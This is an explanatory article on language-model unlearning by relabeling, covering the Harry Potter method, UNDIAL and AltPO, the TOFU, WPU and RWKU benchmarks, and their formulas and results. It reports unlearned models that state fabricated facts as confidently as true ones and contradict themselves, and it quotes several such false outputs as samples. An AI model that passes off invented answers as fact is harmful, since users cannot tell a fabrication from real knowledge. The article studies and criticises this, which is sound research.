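# Fabricated replacement answers after language model unlearning by relabeling

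## What unlearning is and what a model can say afterwards

Machine unlearning is the attempt to remove the effect of selected training data from a finished AI model without retraining it from scratch. *Who's Harry Potter?* (Eldan and Russinovich, 2023) describes one of the first attempts on a large language model, Llama-2 7B, which Meta had released for others to modify. The procedure took about one hour of GPU time and was meant to remove the effect of the Harry Potter novels. Beforehand, the model answered "Who is Harry Potter?" by naming the protagonist of J.K. Rowling's fantasy series. Afterwards it answered that "Harry Potter is a British actor, writer, and director". When prompted for Harry's two best friends, it gave "a talking cat and a dragon". Its scores on seven standard tests of reasoning and common sense changed by no more than 2.3 percentage points.

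The model lost much of its knowledge of the novels and kept most of its general ability. It also gave a false answer in the same tone as a true one, and a user could not tell from the reply that anything was missing.

### How training puts an answer into a model

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, and it writes by choosing one, adding it to the text and repeating. After the words "Harry Potter studies", the original Llama-2 gave "magic" a probability of 22% and "the" 9%. After 120 steps of Eldan and Russinovich's training, the model gave "magic" a probability of zero and "the" 57%.

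Training sets these probabilities. The procedure takes a real text, checks what probability the model gave to each token that actually came next, and adjusts the model's parameters to raise it. The quantity that training reduces is the cross-entropy loss,

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_t \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t}),$$

where θ stands for the parameters, $x_t$ for the token at position t and $x_{<t}$ for everything before it. The loss is small when the model gave high probability to the text it saw. Pre-training runs this procedure over an enormous body of text, mostly from the web. Fine-tuning runs it again on a small, chosen dataset, starting from the pre-trained model.

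A small amount of fine-tuning can teach a model invented facts. In *TOFU*, Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned Llama-2 7B for five passes over a set of questions and answers about authors invented by GPT-4. The model's ROUGE-L recall, which is roughly the share of the correct answer's words that reappear in the model's answer in the same order, rose from 0.36 to 0.98. The loss measures only how well the model predicts the training answers, so the model could learn them even though they were made up.

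Unlearning usually uses the same training methods to remove knowledge. The developer divides the training data into a forget set, whose content the model should lose, and a retain set, which is everything else.

### Reasons for unlearning and the usual standard of success

Eldan and Russinovich's reason for unlearning was copyright, which is still a concern. Several newspapers have sued OpenAI and Microsoft over the alleged use of their articles (Xu, Du and colleagues, 2026, *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*). Privacy is another reason. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right to have their data erased, and Italy's data-protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in 2024, although a court later overturned the decision. Some developers also want to remove dangerous knowledge, such as how to overcome the practical obstacles to making a biological weapon.

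These reasons identify what the model should stop producing, but not what it should produce instead. The usual reference is the retrained model, which the developer would get by training from scratch on only the retain set. Because training involves randomness, retraining would produce a range of possible models. *Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) defines exact unlearning as a procedure whose results follow the same distribution as that range, and approximate unlearning as one whose results fall within a stated distance of it.

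Developers rarely have the retrained model available. Pre-training Llama-2 7B took 184,000 GPU-hours, so developers use a substitute that takes one hour. For dangerous knowledge, the retraining standard is hard even to define, because nobody can list the documents that taught a model chemistry, and someone has to decide how much chemistry to remove. Researchers also disagree about whether an unlearned model should imitate its retrained counterpart at all, since the retrained model might itself guess.

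### Suppression, refusal and relabeling

A model's output after unlearning depends heavily on its training target during unlearning. In one example, the question x is "Where was Wilhelm Wattenbach born?" Wattenbach was a German historian, and the original answer y is the true one, Rantzau, a town in Holstein.

Suppression methods push down the probability of y and do nothing else to the forget set. The simplest is gradient ascent, which reverses the sign of the cross-entropy loss. Training then minimizes

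$$L_{\text{suppression}} = \log p_\theta(y \mid x).$$

This quantity has no floor. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, showed in a simple classifier that the push on an example stays about as strong after the model has stopped predicting it, so the parameters keep moving. In their language model experiments usefulness soon collapsed and the output turned to gibberish. Their alternative, negative preference optimization (NPO), compares the current probability with the probability $p_0$ that the original model gave:

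$$L_{\text{NPO}} = \frac{2}{\beta}\log\left(1+\left(\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}\right)^{\beta}\right).$$

Here β is a positive constant. As the ratio approaches zero, the loss levels off at zero and the push fades. But neither formula contains a replacement for "Rantzau". Next-token probabilities must add up to one, so any probability "Rantzau" loses goes to other tokens, and the forget loss doesn't specify which ones.

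Refusal methods do supply a target, and it is the same for every question: a sentence r such as "I do not know the answer." The loss is ordinary cross-entropy on that sentence,

$$L_{\text{refusal}} = -\log p_\theta(r \mid x).$$

The known weakness of training a model to decline questions is that it may also decline questions it should still answer. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *RWKU*, trained Meta's Llama-3 8B to decline questions about a famous person, then asked it about related subjects it was supposed to remember. Its ROUGE-L recall on those questions fell from 85 to 46 out of 100. On fill-in-the-blank sentences about the same subjects, it fell only from 96 to 87, which suggests that the model had learned to decline things phrased as questions.

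Relabeling replaces the original answer with a substitute ỹ that looks like a real answer, say "Berlin":

$$L_{\text{relabeling}} = -\log p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x).$$

Some methods replace the answer to a question and others rewrite whole passages. Eldan and Russinovich's targets were token-by-token estimates of what a model that had never read the novels would have predicted. Another variant uses a full set of next-token probabilities, called a teacher distribution, as the target and trains the model to reduce the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from it. KL divergence measures how far one probability distribution is from another. It is zero when they are identical and grows as the second gives little probability to outcomes that are likely under the first.

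The refusal and relabeling formulas differ only in the target text. Both also match the loss used to teach Llama-2 about the fictional authors that Maini and colleagues invented. The relabeling formula therefore doesn't distinguish a placeholder such as "Berlin" from an answer the model is meant to learn as fact.

Most methods add a second loss term, ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set, to preserve the model's other knowledge and abilities. Some also combine families of methods, for instance by raising the probability of an invented answer while lowering that of the true one. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *On the Hidden Costs of Counterfactual Knowledge Training in LLM Unlearning* that researchers have increasingly moved towards relabeling. They attribute the shift to the apparent limits of the alternatives, since suppression gives little control over the output and models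 trained to refuse tend to refuse too much. Yoon and colleagues class relabeling as knowledge editing rather than unlearning, arguing that it overwrites the model's behavior without removing the influence of the forget set.

### One question, four kinds of answer

A model can still answer "Rantzau" when asked where Wattenbach was born, even after one of these procedures. In that case the unlearning has failed, at least for that wording of the question.

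After unlearning, a model can produce gibberish, usually because of gradient ascent. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Who's Harry Potter*, used gradient ascent on a set of real people that included the Italian humanist Benedetto Varchi. When asked about Varchi's professions, the model printed the letter V over and over. Gibberish hides the fact but ruins the model's usefulness on the subject. Mekala, Dorna and colleagues (2024) also point out, in *Alternate Preference Optimization for Unlearning Factual Knowledge in Large Language Models*, that nonsense on one particular subject can help an attacker work out what the developer tried to delete.

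After unlearning, a model can abstain. In *Unlearning vs. Obfuscation*, Sun, Manakul and colleagues (2025) trained a model on multiple-choice questions about a person until it gave every option roughly the same probability. When asked about Wattenbach's position at Berlin, the trained model replied that it could not find any information on a person of that name. It declined about 93% of open questions about the people it was meant to forget.

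The model can also fabricate an answer, such as "Berlin", which Sun and colleagues use to illustrate how a relabeled model responds to the birthplace question. In one of their actual transcripts, a model relabeled with an improved version of the Harry Potter method said that Wattenbach, a professor of history at Berlin, was Chancellor of Germany. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, a model relabeled with their reimplementation of the original method described Varchi, a humanist, historian and poet, as a Swiss-Italian mathematician, physicist and engineer, and gave dates of birth and death. Anyone who did not already know the right answers would have little reason to doubt these.

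Entropy helps to separate "Berlin" from a real absence of knowledge. It measures how spread out a set of probabilities is:

$$H = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i.$$

If a model considers three cities equally likely, the entropy is log 3, or about 1.1 in natural logarithms. If it puts all the probability on Berlin, the entropy is zero. Sun and colleagues consider unlearning successful when the model's entropy is about the same as that of a model never trained on the fact. Moving the probability from Rantzau to Berlin changes the answer but leaves the entropy low.

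The three families correspond only loosely to these outputs. Jin and colleagues found that models unlearned with gradient ascent and NPO also tended to give wrong answers, although neither method has a false target. One of Liu and colleagues' relabeling methods, which averages the predictions for many substitute names, led the model to say that the information was unavailable on more than 90% of questions. A single model can also give more than one kind of output. *Unlearners Can Lie* (2026) documents unlearned models that change their answers when a user rephrases the question or follows it up. Relabeling with invented answers differs from the other methods because it trains the model to fabricate, so a model that answers "Berlin" shows that the method has worked as designed.

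### TOFU, WPU and RWKU

Whether "Berlin" counts as a success depends on the scoring, and three benchmarks dominate the evidence on fabricated answers.

TOFU, from Maini and colleagues, consists of 200 fictitious authors with 20 question-and-answer pairs each, all written by GPT-4. Researchers first fine-tune a model on all the authors and then try to make it forget 2, 10 or 20 of them. Because the authors appear nowhere else, fine-tuning a second copy on the remaining authors gives a proper retrained model at small cost. The main score, forget quality, compares the two models through a "truth ratio" for each question in the forget set:

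$$R = \frac{\text{average probability of five wrong answers}}{\text{probability of a reworded correct answer}},$$

with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. If the correct answer is that an author writes historical fiction, a wrong one might be that she writes romance. A statistical test, the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, then checks whether the unlearned and retrained models' ratios could plausibly come from the same distribution. Forget quality is the test's p-value, and a value above 0.05 counts as success. The test penalizes differences in either direction, so a model that favors the wrong answers much more strongly than the retrained model does will also score badly.

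However, forget quality misses a lot because it relies on the probabilities of prewritten sentences and ignores the text the model generates. In Mekala and colleagues' tests on the 20-author version, NPO clearly passed with a forget quality of 0.68, but a second language model acting as judge gave the answers NPO's model wrote about the forgotten authors only 0.20 out of 1 for being sensible and consistent with the question. TOFU's other score, model utility, covers only what the model should keep. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers, from three measures on each of three datasets (the retained authors, real authors and general world facts), so it drops close to zero if any one of the nine does.

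WPU (Wikipedia Person Unlearning), from Liu and colleagues, uses 100 real but lesser-known people whose Wikipedia pages draw fewer than 2,000 views a month, including Wattenbach. It has 476 questions about these people and 493 about unrelated celebrities. Another 1,826 "hard-retain" questions cover things linked from the forgotten people's pages. For example, a model that has forgotten Wattenbach should still know where Rantzau is.

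WPU's criteria conflict on fabrication. GPT-4 rates each answer for privacy, and a false answer can earn the top mark because it leaks nothing. GPT-4 also rates the answer's quality, with instructions to ignore whether it is true. Hallucination avoidance, however, is the share of answers in which the model indicates that the information is unavailable. "Berlin" therefore scores well on privacy and quality but does not count toward hallucination avoidance.

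RWKU (Real-World Knowledge Unlearning), from Jin and colleagues, instead targets 200 of the most famous people with Wikipedia pages, such as Stephen King. It supplies no forget set or retain set for training, so in the standard setup the model writes passages about the target and the unlearning method uses those. The benchmark has 13,131 forget probes, which include fill-in-the-blank sentences, direct questions and adversarial prompts that use role-play, hints or other languages to elicit the answer. Another 11,379 probes test neighboring knowledge. A model that has unlearned King should no longer name the author of *The Shining* but should still name the actor who played Jack Torrance in the film.

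RWKU's forget probes use ROUGE-L recall against the true answer, where lower is better, so "I don't know", a row of repeated letters and a false answer such as "Berlin" can all score the same. RWKU also tests whether the model remains truthful and factually accurate on other subjects, which can reveal damage beyond the target. Because it has no retrained model for comparison, its scores measure how far a model's answers have moved from the truth, but not how close they are to those of a model that never learned about the target.

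## The Harry Potter method and its generic predictions

Eldan and Russinovich wanted a Llama-2 that behaved as if Meta had never trained it on the Harry Potter books. They first considered gradient ascent, but it worked poorly on the novels, and they explained why with two example sentences.

Suppose the text has Harry Potter walk up to someone and say "My name is Harry". Gradient ascent penalizes the model for predicting the last word, but any English speaker could predict it, because the name has already appeared in the sentence. The penalty would damage the model's grasp of the phrase "my name is" without removing its knowledge of the plot. A model can predict most tokens in a novel this way, from its general knowledge of the language.

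The sentence "Harry Potter's two best friends are" depends on the books, and Llama-2 gave almost all the probability to "Ron" or "Hermione". Gradient ascent works badly here. Each step pushes a token's score down in proportion to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token, so a token the model is nearly sure of barely moves. Once "Ron" has fallen far enough, "Hermione" becomes the most likely answer, which still comes from the books.

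Eldan and Russinovich therefore wanted to train the model towards a plausible word unrelated to the novels. For every token in the text, they defined the generic prediction as the prediction of a model that had never trained on the books. They had no such model, so they estimated its predictions by combining a reinforced copy of Llama-2 with a dictionary of replacement names.

### The reinforced model

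Training a model further on a text is easier than making it forget one, so Eldan and Russinovich fine-tuned Llama-2 for three more passes over material about the books and called the result the reinforced model. It completed "His best friends were" with Ron and Hermione even when nothing else in the prompt pointed to Harry Potter. Tokens that became more likely during this extra training probably have some connection to the books, so the remaining tokens are candidates for the generic prediction.

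The comparison uses logits, the raw scores that a model gives to every token before it converts them into probabilities:

$$v_{\text{generic}} = v_{\text{baseline}} - \alpha\,\text{ReLU}(v_{\text{reinforced}} - v_{\text{baseline}}).$$

Each v is a list of logits with one entry per token, and the baseline logits come from the original Llama-2. The ReLU function replaces negative numbers with zero, and α is a positive constant, which Eldan and Russinovich set to 5. If a token's logit rose under reinforcement, its baseline logit is lowered by five times the increase; otherwise it stays the same. The token with the highest resulting logit becomes the generic prediction.

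With invented numbers, the calculation for "Harry Potter went back to class where he saw" might look like this:

| Next token | Baseline logit | Reinforced logit | Generic score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ron | 10 | 12 | 10 − 5 × 2 = 0 |
| Hermione | 9 | 11 | 9 − 5 × 2 = −1 |
| Sarah | 7 | 7 | 7 − 5 × 0 = 7 |

"Sarah" has the highest score and becomes the label that the model trains on.

The formula fails when reinforcement doesn't raise the scores of all book-related tokens. If the reinforced model has learned that Hermione is the likelier person in a particular scene, the score for "Hermione" might rise from 9 to 11 while "Ron" stays at 10. The formula then lowers "Hermione" to −1 and leaves "Ron" at 10, so the label is "Ron". The formula also fails when the original model already predicts the book's wording so confidently that extra training changes little. If "Ron" rose only from 10 to 10.5,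 its generic score would be 7.5, still ahead of "Sarah".

### The dictionary of generic names

A model with no knowledge of Harry Potter would presumably continue "Harry Potter studies" with "art" or "the sciences", as it would for any other person. So Eldan and Russinovich used a dictionary to replace the names in the text and let Llama-2 continue the altered version.

Eldan and Russinovich gave GPT-4 random passages from the novels and asked it to list the expressions specific to the books, each with a substitute that would still fit the passage. The lists covered about 1,500 "anchor terms". "Hogwarts" became "Mystic Academy", "Quidditch" became "Skyball", "Slytherin" became "Serpent House" and "Harry" became "Jon". They replaced the anchor terms in the books with these substitutes, ran the translated text through the original Llama-2 and recorded its predictions. They then trained the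 model to make the same predictions when given the untranslated text.

Eldan and Russinovich considered a shortcut, giving the word "Harry" the model's internal representation of "Jon". They rejected it because the model would keep all the knowledge under another name, and a user could recover it by making the same swap in the prompt and translating the reply back. They wanted to break the link between Harry Potter and things like magic and Hogwarts.

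Eldan and Russinovich acknowledged that GPT-4 already knew the novels and may have drawn on that knowledge when it chose the dictionary's terms. Preliminary experiments suggested that a model without such knowledge could still extract useful terms, and they thought counting unusual phrases might help. They were less sure about non-fiction, which has fewer distinctive names and often conveys ideas that no list of substitutions would cover.

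### From the novels to a training set

The training text contained the novels themselves, at 2.1 million tokens, and another million tokens of synthetic discussions, blog posts and encyclopedia-style entries about them. Eldan and Russinovich divided it into blocks of 512 tokens and processed each block as follows:

1. Replace the anchor terms with their generic versions.
2. Run the original Llama-2 on the translated block.
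3. Run the reinforced model on the untranslated block.
4. Apply the formula, using the logits from step 2 as the baseline, and take the top-scoring token at each position as the label.

They then fine-tuned the original Llama-2 on the untranslated text with these labels for about 150 steps.

The change of baseline in step 4 deals with both of the formula's failures. The translated text contains much less evidence for "Ron", so Llama-2 might give it a logit of 4 instead of 10. The reinforced model reads the untranslated text and might still give it 10. The difference is now 6, and the generic score is 4 − 5 × 6 = −26. "Ron" ends up with a low score even if reinforcement hasn't raised its logit at all, because the baseline predictions come from text that no longer points to the books.

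Eldan and Russinovich published a sample block from a scene in which Hermione clutches at Ron. The label for "Ron" is "her", "Harry" becomes "Jack", "wands" becomes "gaze", and the first piece of "Ravenclaw" becomes "the". The model still sees the original words, including "Hermione" and "Ron", as context at every position, but it learns to continue as though the names meant nothing in particular. Each label is a single word that fits its place. The labels contain no false biography of Harry Potter, and the model produces one itself when someone asks for a biography.

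### "Hi, my name is Jon"

Replacing names creates a problem when a name appears more than once. In a sentence like "Harry said, 'Hi, my name is Harry'", the translation changes both names to "Jon". But the training input is the original text, so the model is trained to predict "Jon" as the second name even though the first is still "Harry". Eldan and Russinovich found that this led the trained model to write inconsistent text.

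They excluded an anchor term from the loss from its second appearance in a block onwards. They also lowered the logits of the generic versions of terms that had already appeared, so that after "Harry" the word "Jon" was less likely to become a label. The drawback is that later mentions of a name, which are often the majority, do nothing to weaken the model's association with the books. They also had to track which original token each prediction belonged to, because "Mystic Academy" and "Hogwarts" may have different numbers of tokens, and the Llama-2 tokenizer splits "Harry" differently depending on whether a space comes before it.

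Liu and colleagues had to reimplement the method because the original code was not available. They removed the cause instead by changing the substitute name back to the original in the model's predictions before training. The person therefore keeps one name throughout, and only the knowledge about that person changes. Liu and colleagues also offer a causal interpretation of the procedure.

### Results

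Eldan and Russinovich used two "familiarity" scores to measure how much knowledge of the novels remained in the model. For the first, GPT-4 wrote 300 prompts from random passages of the novels and rated the model's completions from 0 to 3 for signs of familiarity with the books. The score ignored ratings of 0 and 1 and gave a 3 five times the weight of a 2. GPT-4 turned out to be unreliable at rating, so the researchers also inspected the final model's completions by hand. For the second score, they sorted the likely next tokens for 30 prompts into those specific to Harry Potter and those that were generic, then averaged the total probability of the specific ones across the prompts.

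| Fine-tuning steps | 0 | 20 | 60 | 120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiarity, from completions | 0.290 | 0.040 | 0.017 | 0.007 |
| Familiarity, from probabilities | 0.244 | 0.062 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| ARC, harder science questions | 0.440 | 0.431 | 0.417 | 0.414 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a sensible ending | 0.577 | 0.569 | 0.562 | 0.557 |
| WinoGrande, common sense | 0.663 | 0.676 | 0.666 | 0.657 |

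Most of the drop in familiarity came in the first 20 steps, when the benchmark scores had hardly changed. The completion score reached 0.007 after 80 steps and stayed there, while the benchmark scores kept falling slightly. The largest loss after 120 steps was 2.6 percentage points, on ARC, compared with 2.3 points in the main comparison.

The probabilities for "Harry Potter studies" changed more gradually:

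| Next token | 0 steps | 20 steps | 60 steps | 100 steps | 120 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| magic | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| at | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.09 |
| the | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| Div | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| law | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.03 |

"Div", presumably the start of the Hogwarts subject "Divination", disappeared within 20 steps. The more general word "magic" was still at 18% after 60 steps.

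Neither half of the method worked as well alone. With only the reinforced model, no combination of settings reduced the completion score by more than "a factor of 0.3", and the model still answered basic prompts such as the one about Harry's best friends. The dictionary alone (α set to zero) could reduce familiarity to the same level as the full method, but it lowered benchmark scores more. WinoGrande fell to 0.61 and ARC's easier questions to 0.70, against 0.657 and 0.724 for the full method after 120 steps. So the dictionary did most of the unlearning, and the reinforced model limited the drop in benchmark scores.

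Eldan and Russinovich defined success as imitating a model retrained without the books, but they did not compare their Llama-2 with one. They also tested Phi-1.5, a smaller Microsoft model trained only on synthetic data, after adding the books to its training. The original Phi-1.5 could have served as a rough stand-in for the retrained model, but they reported only that the results were very similar in kind to those for Llama-2.

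### What the scores missed

Neither familiarity score measures whether an answer is true. GPT-4 was instructed to rate completions by looking for references to the books that were not already in the prompt. A completion with none gets a 0, the best result. The unlearned model continued "Ron and Hermione went" with "to the park to play some basketball", which counts as a success. An admission of ignorance or an invented biography would also get a 0.

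The probability score also fails to detect false replacement answers. One prompt describes a student in a Defense Against the Dark Arts class who feels the scar on his, and the next word in the books is "forehead". The probability of its first piece, "fore", fell from 100% to 19% in 120 steps, while "hand" rose from zero to 62%. This counts as a good score, even though the model would now usually put Harry Potter's scar on his hand. The seven benchmarks couldn't detect the problem either, because they test things like science, reading comprehension and common sense.

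The format of the prompts made fabrication even harder to notice. Eldan and Russinovich told GPT-4 to write most of them as statements or story fragments and to avoid explicit questions. A model that continues a story about Ron and Hermione with a game of basketball misleads nobody, but the same invention in answer to a question would be a false statement.

Eldan and Russinovich's samples include a few fabricated answers. When asked to list famous fictional schools, the unlearned model named "Hogwarts School for Magic" and credited it to the "Harry Hex" series by Sarah Pinborough. Pinborough is a real English novelist, but the series doesn't exist. Eldan and Russinovich counted this answer as a flaw because the word "Hogwarts" had survived, but they didn't comment on the false attribution. In another sample, the model identified Snape, a teacher at Hogwarts, as a character from the television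 comedy *The Fresh Prince of Bel-Air*.

In a blog post about the work, Eldan and Russinovich wrote that without knowledge of the books "the model resorts to hallucination". They attributed this to an inherent trait of Llama-2, which often invents an answer when asked about something unfamiliar, rather than to their procedure, and they left the problem to future work. Llama-2 does invent answers, but the choice of training targets also made a difference. Liu and colleagues got the chat version of the same model to abstain on most questions by averaging over many substitute names.

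### Answers from the released model

Eldan and Russinovich released their model and invited others to look for traces of the books. Testers also found many false statements, which contradicted one another. The paper's sample output describes Harry Potter as a British actor, while one that Microsoft published with the model describes him as a 25-year-old Australian with type 1 diabetes who wants to share his experience of monitoring his glucose.

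Qu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *The Frontier of Data Erasure*, asked the model related questions and compared its replies. One reply described *Harry Potter and the Chamber of Secrets* as a mystery by Chris Moriarty about a thief and con artist. Another attributed it to Mark P. Swift and described Harry as a young detective. They then asked how each two of Harry's mother Lily, his father James, and James's friend Sirius Black were related. The model placed each pair in a different invented series by a different author. When asked whether J.K. Rowling had written the Harry Potter books, it answered no and named the children's author Michael Morpurgo. When asked who had written them, it replied that there was no such series and credited Rowling with the Harry Hole crime novels, which are by Jo Nesbø.

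Qu and colleagues tested the model informally. They reported fewer than a dozen replies and no rate of false answers, so their tests show that the model can contradict itself but not how often it does. Their prompts did include direct questions, which the original evaluation had mostly avoided. They argued that a model unable to summarize the book should say that the information is not accessible, since it's generally a bad idea to generate false content on purpose.

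Telling the model not to invent anything didn't reliably help. In *The Boy Who Survived*, Shostack (2024) asked it what a muggle was and told it not to make anything up if it didn't know. On one attempt, it correctly defined a muggle as a person without magic and named Harry Potter as the source, which shows that some knowledge had survived, but it also said that Terry Pratchett wrote the books.

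### Deliberate imagination and UNDIAL

A few months after the Harry Potter work, Dong, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Unmemorization in Large Language Models via Self-Distillation and Deliberate Imagination*, proposed a simpler form of relabeling, which they later renamed UNDIAL. It needs no reinforced model and no dictionary. The original model reads the text it is meant to forget and produces logits at each position. The method lowers the logit of the memorized token by a constant γ and leaves the others alone:

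$$q_t = \text{softmax}(z_t - \gamma\, e_{i_t}).$$

Here $z_t$ is the list of logits at position t, and $e_{i_t}$ is a list of zeros with a single 1 at the memorized token. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities, which gives the teacher distribution $q_t$. A copy of the model then trains to match $q_t$ at every position. This is called self-distillation, because the model learns from an altered version of its own predictions. In a variant, training covers only nouns and names, since words such as "the" and "of" seldom reveal memorized text.

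Dong and colleagues presented making up answers as the aim of their method. They compared the model to a teacher who is asked for a UK postcode and makes up "ABC123" to avoid giving out a real one. They called hallucination unguided imagination and their own method controlled imagination. The difference is in the purpose of the training, though, which a reader can't see from the answer.

The Harry Potter example also shows a limit of the method. If the logits are 10 for "Ron", 9 for "Hermione" and 7 for "Sarah", and γ is 10, then the logit for "Ron" falls to 0. If these were the only three tokens, "Hermione" would get about 88% of the probability and "Sarah" about 12%. Replacing "Ron" with "Hermione" is the problem that led Eldan and Russinovich to look for generic predictions. It matters less for Dong and colleagues' goal of stopping a model from reciting passages word for word, since any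 change of wording achieves that.

They tested the method on GPT-Neo, a family of small open models, using 200-token passages the models were known to have memorized. For the largest model, with 2.7 billion parameters, a measure of how many three-token sequences it reproduced from the originals fell from 0.389 to 0.089, while its average score on six tests of language understanding stayed at 0.582. In a later test on BBC News articles with Llama-2 7B, the method preserved more of the model's usefulness than gradient ascent or NPO, although it did not train on a retain set. For the memorized passages, they measured overlap with the original text and the quality of the writing, but not whether the new text was true.

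## Training on invented alternative answers

The labels in Eldan and Russinovich's method were single tokens, and none was a false claim about Harry Potter. In alternate preference optimization (AltPO), Mekala and colleagues instead had a model write complete false answers, then trained it to prefer them to the true ones.

The method is meant to address problems with suppression and refusal. Suppression with NPO gives the model no replacement for the original answer, while refusal training teaches it a stock sentence, "I don't know", that looks nothing like its earlier answers. Mekala and colleagues argued that learning such a sentence requires larger parameter changes and makes training unstable. When they asked a model trained this way about the profession of a fictional author's father, it replied "hh alloof. hopefully." They expected a false answer in the same form as the true one to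 be easier to learn and do less damage.

### How the model writes the alternatives

AltPO starts from a Llama-2 7B chat model already trained on TOFU's fictional authors. For each question in the forget set, the researchers prompted the model with the question, its original answer and the instruction to "write another version of the answer with some alternate plausible facts". They included no examples in the prompt because examples biased the results. They sampled five alternatives per question, with enough randomness that the answers would usually differ.

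One question asks what the parents of the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa do for a living. In the original answer, the father is a civil engineer and the mother is unemployed. The model's five alternatives were:

1. a florist and a renowned chef
2. a renowned chef and a leading scientist
3. a renowned chef and a leading scientist again, in the same words
4. a dentist and a financial advisor
5. an audiologist and a veterinarian

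The samples can overlap, as the repeated answer shows. For a question about how another author's parents influenced his work, three of the five alternatives used the same two professions, painter and author.

### Direct preference optimization

AltPO trains on these answers with direct preference optimization (DPO), a general method for fine-tuning a model on pairs of answers to the same question. One answer in each pair is preferred and the other is rejected. Developers often use DPO to teach a chatbot which kinds of reply people like better. In AltPO, the preferred answer is an invented alternative ỹ and the rejected answer is the original y:

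$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\frac{2}{\beta}\log \sigma(\beta m), \qquad m = \log\frac{p_\theta(\tilde{y} \mid x)}{p_0(\tilde{y} \mid x)} - \log\frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}.$$

As in NPO, $p_0$ is the probability the model gave before unlearning and β is a positive constant. The logistic function, $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$, turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The margin m is the change in the alternative's log-probability minus the change in the original answer's. Removing the alternative from the formula leaves the NPO loss.

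Suppose β is 0.1. At the start of training, neither answer's probability has changed, so the margin m is 0, σ(0) is 0.5 and the loss is −20 × log 0.5, or about 13.9. If training then raises the alternative's log-probability by 2 and lowers the original answer's by 3, the alternative becomes about 7 times as likely and the original about a twentieth as likely. The margin is now 5, σ(0.5) is about 0.622 and the loss has fallen to about 9.5.

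The push on the margin also weakens as training goes on, unlike in gradient ascent. The strength of the push is 2(1 − σ(βm)), which is 1 at the start, about 0.76 when m is 5 and 0.5 when m reaches 11.

This loss depends only on the margin, so it would also be 9.5 if the alternative had risen by 5 and the original hadn't moved, or if both had become less likely and the original had fallen by 5 more. The formula also doesn't depend on which answer is true. The answers are strings of tokens, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected, and if they were swapped, the same formula would train the model back towards the true answer.

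AltPO averages the DPO loss over the alternatives and adds ordinary cross-entropy on the retain set:

$$L_{\text{AltPO}} = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{i=1}^{5} L_{\text{DPO}}(\tilde{y}_i, y \mid x) - w \log p_\theta(y_r \mid x_r).$$

Here $x_r$ and $y_r$ are a question and answer from the retain set, and $w$ is the weight of that term. Using five alternatives per question makes the training data five times as large, so the researchers trained for two passes instead of ten to match the computation used by other methods.

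### Results on TOFU

The main test was to forget 20 of TOFU's 200 authors. These are the averages over three runs on Llama-2:

| Model | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before unlearning | 2.2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Retrained model | 1.0 | 0.62 | 1.0 |
| Gradient ascent | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.35 | 0.97 |
| NPO | 0.68 | 0.64 | 0.20 |
| Preferring "I don't know" | 0.37 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
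| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.86 |

NPO, the refusal method and AltPO all passed the 0.05 threshold for forget quality. AltPO scored only slightly higher than NPO. When the task was to forget 10 authors, AltPO scored 0.26 and NPO 0.24, and AltPO's score varied by about 0.17 between runs. The two methods differ much more in forget utility, which Mekala and colleagues introduced alongside AltPO.

To calculate forget utility, a second language model, GPT-4o mini, scores each answer about a forgotten author 0 or 1. An answer gets a 1 if it is a clear refusal, or if it is coherent and doesn't contradict the question. An answer that changes the author's name gets a 0, and AltPO lost points mainly because its model sometimes altered names slightly. GPT-4o mini is instructed to consider only the question and the answer, so a false statement that fits the question doesn't lower the score. Mekala and colleagues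 intended this because they thought a model should respond sensibly about people it has never heard of, even if it makes up the details.

After AltPO, the model generated the answer that Hsiao Yun-Hwa's father was a well-known actor and the mother a dedicated military officer. Under the judge's rules, this scores the same as the true answer. It matches none of the five alternatives listed above, which suggests that the model had learned to produce answers of the right kind rather than simply repeat its training targets.

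The NPO figure of 0.20 comes from the paper's main results, but the paper's table of ablations (tests that remove one part of a method at a time) gives NPO a forget utility of 0.52 and AltPO 0.88. AltPO scores higher than NPO in both, but the size of the gap is uncertain.

The researchers also compared how often the unlearned and retrained models wrote gibberish, using the same kind of statistical test as for forget quality. On Llama-2, AltPO passed with a value of 0.92 and NPO failed. On the smaller Llama-3.2 3B, AltPO passed on forget quality with 0.51 but failed the gibberish test with about 0.00003, and the other unlearning methods did even worse. For every method, the researchers tried many training settings and kept the ones with the best combination of forget quality and model utility. The results therefore show what each method can achieve when a developer can tune it against the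 benchmark, which a developer without a retrained model could not do.

AltPO has since become one of the standard methods for comparison. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025) included it in *OpenUnlearning*, a shared library of nine unlearning methods. They ranked eight methods on ten measures, and SimNPO, a simplified form of NPO that uses no alternative answers, came first, although they cautioned that the ranking procedure had limitations.

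### Training on the alternatives alone

If a model learns a new answer, it might seem that the old one would fade without further effort. Mekala and colleagues tested this by removing the part of the loss that pushes the original answer down. The ablation results, again for 20 authors, were as follows:

| Training on the forget set | Forget quality | Model utility | Forget utility |
|---|---|---|---|
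| Alternatives only, cross-entropy | 2.2 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| Alternatives only, DPO-style loss | 2.5 × 10⁻¹² | 0.61 | 0.95 |
| Alternatives plus gradient ascent on the original | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| AltPO | 0.74 | 0.62 | 0.88 |

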